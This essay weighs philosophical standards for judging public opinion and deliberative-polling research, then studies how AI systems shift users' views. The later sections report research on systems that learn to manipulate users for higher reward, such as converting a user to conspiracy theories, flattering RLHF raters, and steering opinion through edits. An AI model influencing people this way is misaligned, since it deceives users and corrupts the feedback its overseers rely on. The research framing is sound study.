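In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a rule is valid if everyone it affects could agree to it in rational discussion. In an ideal discussion, anyone may take part and question any claim, and people are swayed by the better argument rather than by money, threats or deception.

An investigator can partly check this by finding out who could speak and who could reply, which doesn't require guessing what anyone would think in other circumstances. Support for the sale fails this check because opponents had no newspaper. It would fail even if all the supporters kept their opinion after hearing the other side, since they formed it while one side controlled the discussion. A modest remedy is for the council to give opponents equal space for a few months and then ask again.

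However, no real discussion meets Habermas's conditions, because some people always have more money, free time or skill with words. Applied strictly, the standard would also rule out the earlier 65% majority against the sale, which may have rested on habit and a few outspoken people. It works better as a scale, on which a town with one newspaper scores lower than a town with two. Even in the fairest meeting, people may also keep opinions they formed under unfair conditions.

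### No collective will before the count

These standards assume that the town has a will that someone could find or distort. The historian Pierre Rosanvallon argues instead that "the people" has no single will until some procedure, such as an election or a poll, represents it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, apply his view to consultations that use AI. They argue that reasonable counting rules can pick different winners from the same votes, as happened with the ten raters' three responses. They also argue that the procedure affects what people say. Voting in secret protects people from pressure but means they don't have to answer for their choice, and it isn't obvious whether a secret or a public vote better reveals what the group "really" wants.

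The town's poll offered only a sale or no sale. If borrowing money for the repairs had also been an option, 45% might have chosen that, 35% a sale and 20% neither of these. In Rosanvallon's view, neither poll would show what the town wanted before anyone asked.

Some polls are still better than others. Revel and Pénigaud want "reasonable representations", which respond to real changes in people's preferences, help citizens understand themselves as a group, and remain open to correction. The invented net neutrality comments fail the first requirement because the lead generators would have produced the same comments whatever people thought. The 60% poll meets it because it accurately recorded a real change. The main weakness of this approach is that it offers much weaker grounds for objecting to shaped majorities than to fabricated ones.

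It also leaves the council without a decision. Revel and Pénigaud say the results of AI-assisted consultations should guide public discussion but not bind anyone. The authority to sell the waterworks then has to come from somewhere else, such as an election in which voters can remove the council.

The four standards conflict in theory, but all of them allow the council to change the conditions that worry the critics and then ask the residents again. Brandt's followers would learn more about what residents think when they are better informed, and Habermas's would get a fairer discussion. Someone who respects only stated preferences can also accept the new answer, because the residents still state it themselves.

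### Four ways to test an opinion

The easiest test is to ask the question again. People with no settled opinion often give a different answer, as in Converse's interviews, and repeating the question also exposes careless ratings of chatbot responses. Asking again several months after a campaign ends is more informative, because it can reveal a majority that lasts only as long as someone pays to maintain it. But the test misses lasting influence. Supporters of the sale might give the same answer for twenty years without ever hearing about the nearby town. The test can also raise a false alarm if people have changed their minds for good reasons.

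Rewording the question, ideally by letting opponents write a rival version, reveals answers that depend on the wording. But it can't reveal a gap in what people know, because people who don't know a fact can't consider it if neither version mentions it.

A third test presents the opposing case that people hadn't heard. One random half of the sample answers as before, and the other half first reads about the nearby town's bills, along with the company's reply. If support is 60% in the first half and 45% in the second, the original majority depended at least partly on the omission. The researchers should ask again some weeks later, since an argument can have a brief effect just because it is recent. If support is 60% in both halves, the opposing case may be weak, or ten minutes of reading may be too little to undo two years of one-sided news.

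In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams suggested a more searching test, which is whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they came to hold it. The council could tell residents that the company owned the newspaper and chose its stories, then ask whether they still want to sell. Anyone who had trusted the paper as an independent source would then have a reason to reconsider. But an opinion with a suspicious origin can still be right, and a resident may reply that the leaking pipes are still a reason to sell.

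Opinions can also survive this test for bad reasons. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and told them they had done well or badly. The researchers then revealed that they had fixed the scores in advance, but the students' estimates of their own ability still leaned towards the false scores. Similarly, in the biased autocomplete experiments, telling writers about the bias afterwards didn't reduce its effect. Those writers' survey answers would look the same whether they had thought about their new opinions and endorsed them or had been unable to undo the influence.

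The disclosure can itself sway residents, and a rival could misuse it. A second company that wants the waterworks might truthfully tell residents who paid for the newspaper without mentioning that it pays the leading opponents. A fair disclosure would cover the money on both sides.

### America in One Room

Deliberative polling is the most thorough of these tests that researchers have carried out on a large scale. In James Fishkin's method, a random sample first answers an ordinary survey. Over several days, its members then read arguments for and against each proposal in briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end, they answer the same questions again in private. The groups don't vote or try to reach agreement, which reduces the pressure to go along with others.

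*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a version called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions at home. The participants met in groups of about 13 to consider 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.

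Some opinions changed a great deal. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic opposition to this rose from 58% to 75%. Republican support for DACA, a programme that protects people whose parents brought them to the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised, meaning roughly that most Democrats and most Republicans were on opposite sides and at least 15% of each party took the most extreme position. The parties' average positions moved closer together on 20 of these. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy, the gap between the parties grew from 4.6 to 5.0 points on a ten-point scale, so the claim in Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* that all 26 showed depolarisation can't be true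 of the party averages.

The article may be counting the people who started at 0 or 10, who did move inwards on the Green New Deal. But people who start at an extreme can only move inwards, so even careless answers would make this group look more moderate the second time. Comparing them with control-group members who started at the same extremes would show how much of the movement came from deliberation.

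### What happened afterwards

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the participants again ten months later. They combined the answers on the 26 polarised proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative):

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
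| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |

About 70% of the shift on immigration had disappeared, and even more of the shifts on the economy and foreign policy. Health care looks like an exception, but by July 2020 the pandemic had given everyone new reasons to think about it. Compared with the control group, participants apparently showed no lasting change in their policy opinions.

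Fishkin and his co-authors reply that a consultation needs people's considered judgement at the time, and that memories fade once they return to their usual news and friends. That is a good answer for a council that wants advice before a decision, but it helps less in working out which opinion was the participants' own. The results in the table could mean that the weekend freed them from one-sided news for a while, or that it was a strong influence that wore off like any other.

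The weekend did have one lasting effect, which was on voting. Participants voted differently from the control group in the 2020 presidential election, and Persuasion reports that they voted overwhelmingly in line with the policy views they held at the end of the weekend. The researchers attribute this to greater engagement with politics. If so, deliberation may have had a more lasting effect on how people acted on their opinions than on the opinions themselves.

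Researchers have since applied the method to AI policy. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on proposals from a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions about consumers. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, plus control groups. Even with perfect random sampling, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points for the national sample and 14 for Colorado, so a 55% majority in either could be due to chance. The lab also works with Meta and other companies on an Industry-Wide Forum, whose 2026 round covers public attitudes to AI agents.

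### Who writes the briefing

Critics object that deliberative polling returns agenda control to the organisers, who choose the proposals, write the briefing, invite the experts and train the moderators. Revel and Pénigaud point out that participants must still choose among preset options, and that the result is what the public *would* think under certain conditions, not what it thinks now. If 45% of a deliberating sample favoured selling the waterworks while 60% of the town still did, the council would have two genuine but opposing majorities.

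To guard against bias, the organisers of America in One Room took the proposals from presidential candidates of both parties and other policy makers. Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee checked the briefing, and each small group agreed on its own questions for the experts. Afterwards, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Opinions also moved to the right on the economy and to the left elsewhere, which counts against a simple partisan slant.

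These precautions work best against biases that someone in the process would notice. Participants can't report an influence they didn't recognise, and a committee of Republicans and Democrats may overlook an option that neither party wants. Fishkin and his colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little, if at all. This suggests that the briefing isn't enough to change opinions on its own, although it could still steer the discussions. A stronger check would be for two rival teams to each write a briefing and run a poll on the same question. If both samples reached similar conclusions, the organisers' choices would be a less likely explanation for the result.

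It matters who runs such events because the results can influence people who weren't there. Sloman, Kupor and Yokum (2021), in *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference?*, told 99 people how opinions had changed at conferences like Fishkin's, without giving them any of the arguments. When they read that support at a conference for "baby bonds" (government savings accounts for newborns) had fallen from 43% to 13%, their own support fell from 70% to 47%. Their opinions also moved on the minimum wage and immigration, but not significantly on foreign aid.

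The first study had no comparison group, so some readers may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Later studies, which compared people who saw the results with people who didn't, also found that opinions shifted on several policies. Sloman and colleagues see this as a cheap way to share the benefits of deliberation. Following an impartial sample of fellow citizens can be sensible, but a company that ran a slanted conference could use the same effect to win over the town without giving anyone a reason to agree. Sloman and colleagues accept that a conference's impartiality would be in doubt if its organisers had an interest in the outcome.

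### An AI system that changes the person it serves

The waterworks company only had to change the residents' opinions once, but an AI system could influence its users, learn from their new opinions and influence them again. Carroll and colleagues study this problem with reward functions, which score each thing the system does according to what the user wants. Alignment methods usually assume that these scores stay the same.

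In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them and scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores every later showing at +100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, a system that adds up his scores as he gives them learns to convert him, because three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

Other targets have problems too. If the system maximises Bob's final opinion of everything it did, its incentive to convert him is even stronger, because once he believes, he approves of the first showing too. If it uses only his initial scores, it doesn't convert him. But if Bob was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he later comes to dislike them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compare ordinary RLHF to maximising the final opinion, because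 raters judge a response after reading it, by which time it may already have flattered or misled them.

They examined eight possible targets and found that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the user would be at least as satisfied as without it. In Bob's case, the system would do nothing. The examples are deliberately simple and don't show how often real systems learn to change their users.

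We also can't tell from the scores whether an influence is good. A difficult course of study that Bob dreads now but would value afterwards could get exactly the same scores as the conspiracy theories, yet many people would want the system to encourage him to take it. To treat the two cases differently, the system's designers need a view of which changes in people's values are legitimate, which Brandt and Habermas tried to provide.

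### Loops across a whole population

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population whose norms are changing. At that scale, a false record can make itself true. Suppose that 49% of the public support a policy, but a slanted question records 52%. A developer trains a popular chatbot to take the majority's side, and each year it persuades 5% of the people who still disagree. After one year, real support is 51.6%. After ten years it is 69%, and an honest poll would confirm the majority that the first poll had invented. (This assumes that everyone uses the chatbot and nothing pushes the other way.)

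Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a similar loop for beliefs about facts. Each user tells an AI what she believes, and the AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. She treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she said. The AI then learns her more confident belief and passes it on to everyone else. If the AI gives each of *n* users' beliefs a weight of *a*, and each user gives the AI's report a weight of *b*, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own belief, the group locks in on a false belief when:

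*n* × *a* × *b* > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But the result depends on the AI treating every user as additional evidence. If it averaged their beliefs, *a* would be 1/100, and lock-in would occur only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Users in the model also never talk to one another.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people and the authority they consulted. In one run, on the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the simulated people began divided but held nearly identical opinions after 200 rounds. But language models may converge more easily than real people. In records of real conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models, the researchers found sudden, lasting drops in the variety of concepts in users' messages after new versions came out. The drops fit the theory, but they could also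 have occurred because the new versions attracted different users and tasks, and variety increased in some cases.

An AI can start such a loop without arguing with anyone. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked language models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving their meaning. The models still pushed the text in particular directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

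To see how such edits could add up, suppose that everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). People give 20% of the weight to their original opinion and 80% to the posts they read. The AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 1, so a post at 0.5 becomes 0.55. Readers then write slightly more favourable posts, which the AI edits in turn. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, the average opinion *x* settles where:

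*x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.1)

The solution is about 0.64, so the total shift is nearly three times the first edit. If people gave half the weight to their original opinions, the average would stop at about 0.55. A small group could control the direction of such edits. When the researchers tested X's published instructions for explaining posts, they found that Grok supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts favouring abortion rights. They traced the difference to a single guideline.

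These loops push everyone the same way, but similar loops could drive groups apart. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. They trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, 90% of it from Democrats for one model and 90% from Republicans for the other. The trained models gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. Some of these differences may come from random variation in training, but on average they followed the parties' views in every run.

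In a smaller test, mixing the two groups' feedback reduced disagreement between the models from 32% of questions to 4%. Real audiences are probably less divided than 90 to 10, and the feedback didn't come from real users. Pooling also has a drawback if Qiu and colleagues are right, because it brings everyone closer to the single shared source that their loop requires.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring and governing an AI system's influence on people's preferences in its own right. A developer could survey people before releasing a system and give some of them, chosen at random, a version that takes no position on certain subjects. Any later difference between the groups' views would estimate the system's influence. The comparison would become less reliable as the groups talked to each other, and hard to make once nearly everyone had used similar systems for years.

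The developer could avoid the loop by training only on opinions collected before the system existed. But a model trained this way in 1950 would have kept repeating that year's majority views on race and the role of women, and could have slowed changes that later majorities welcomed.
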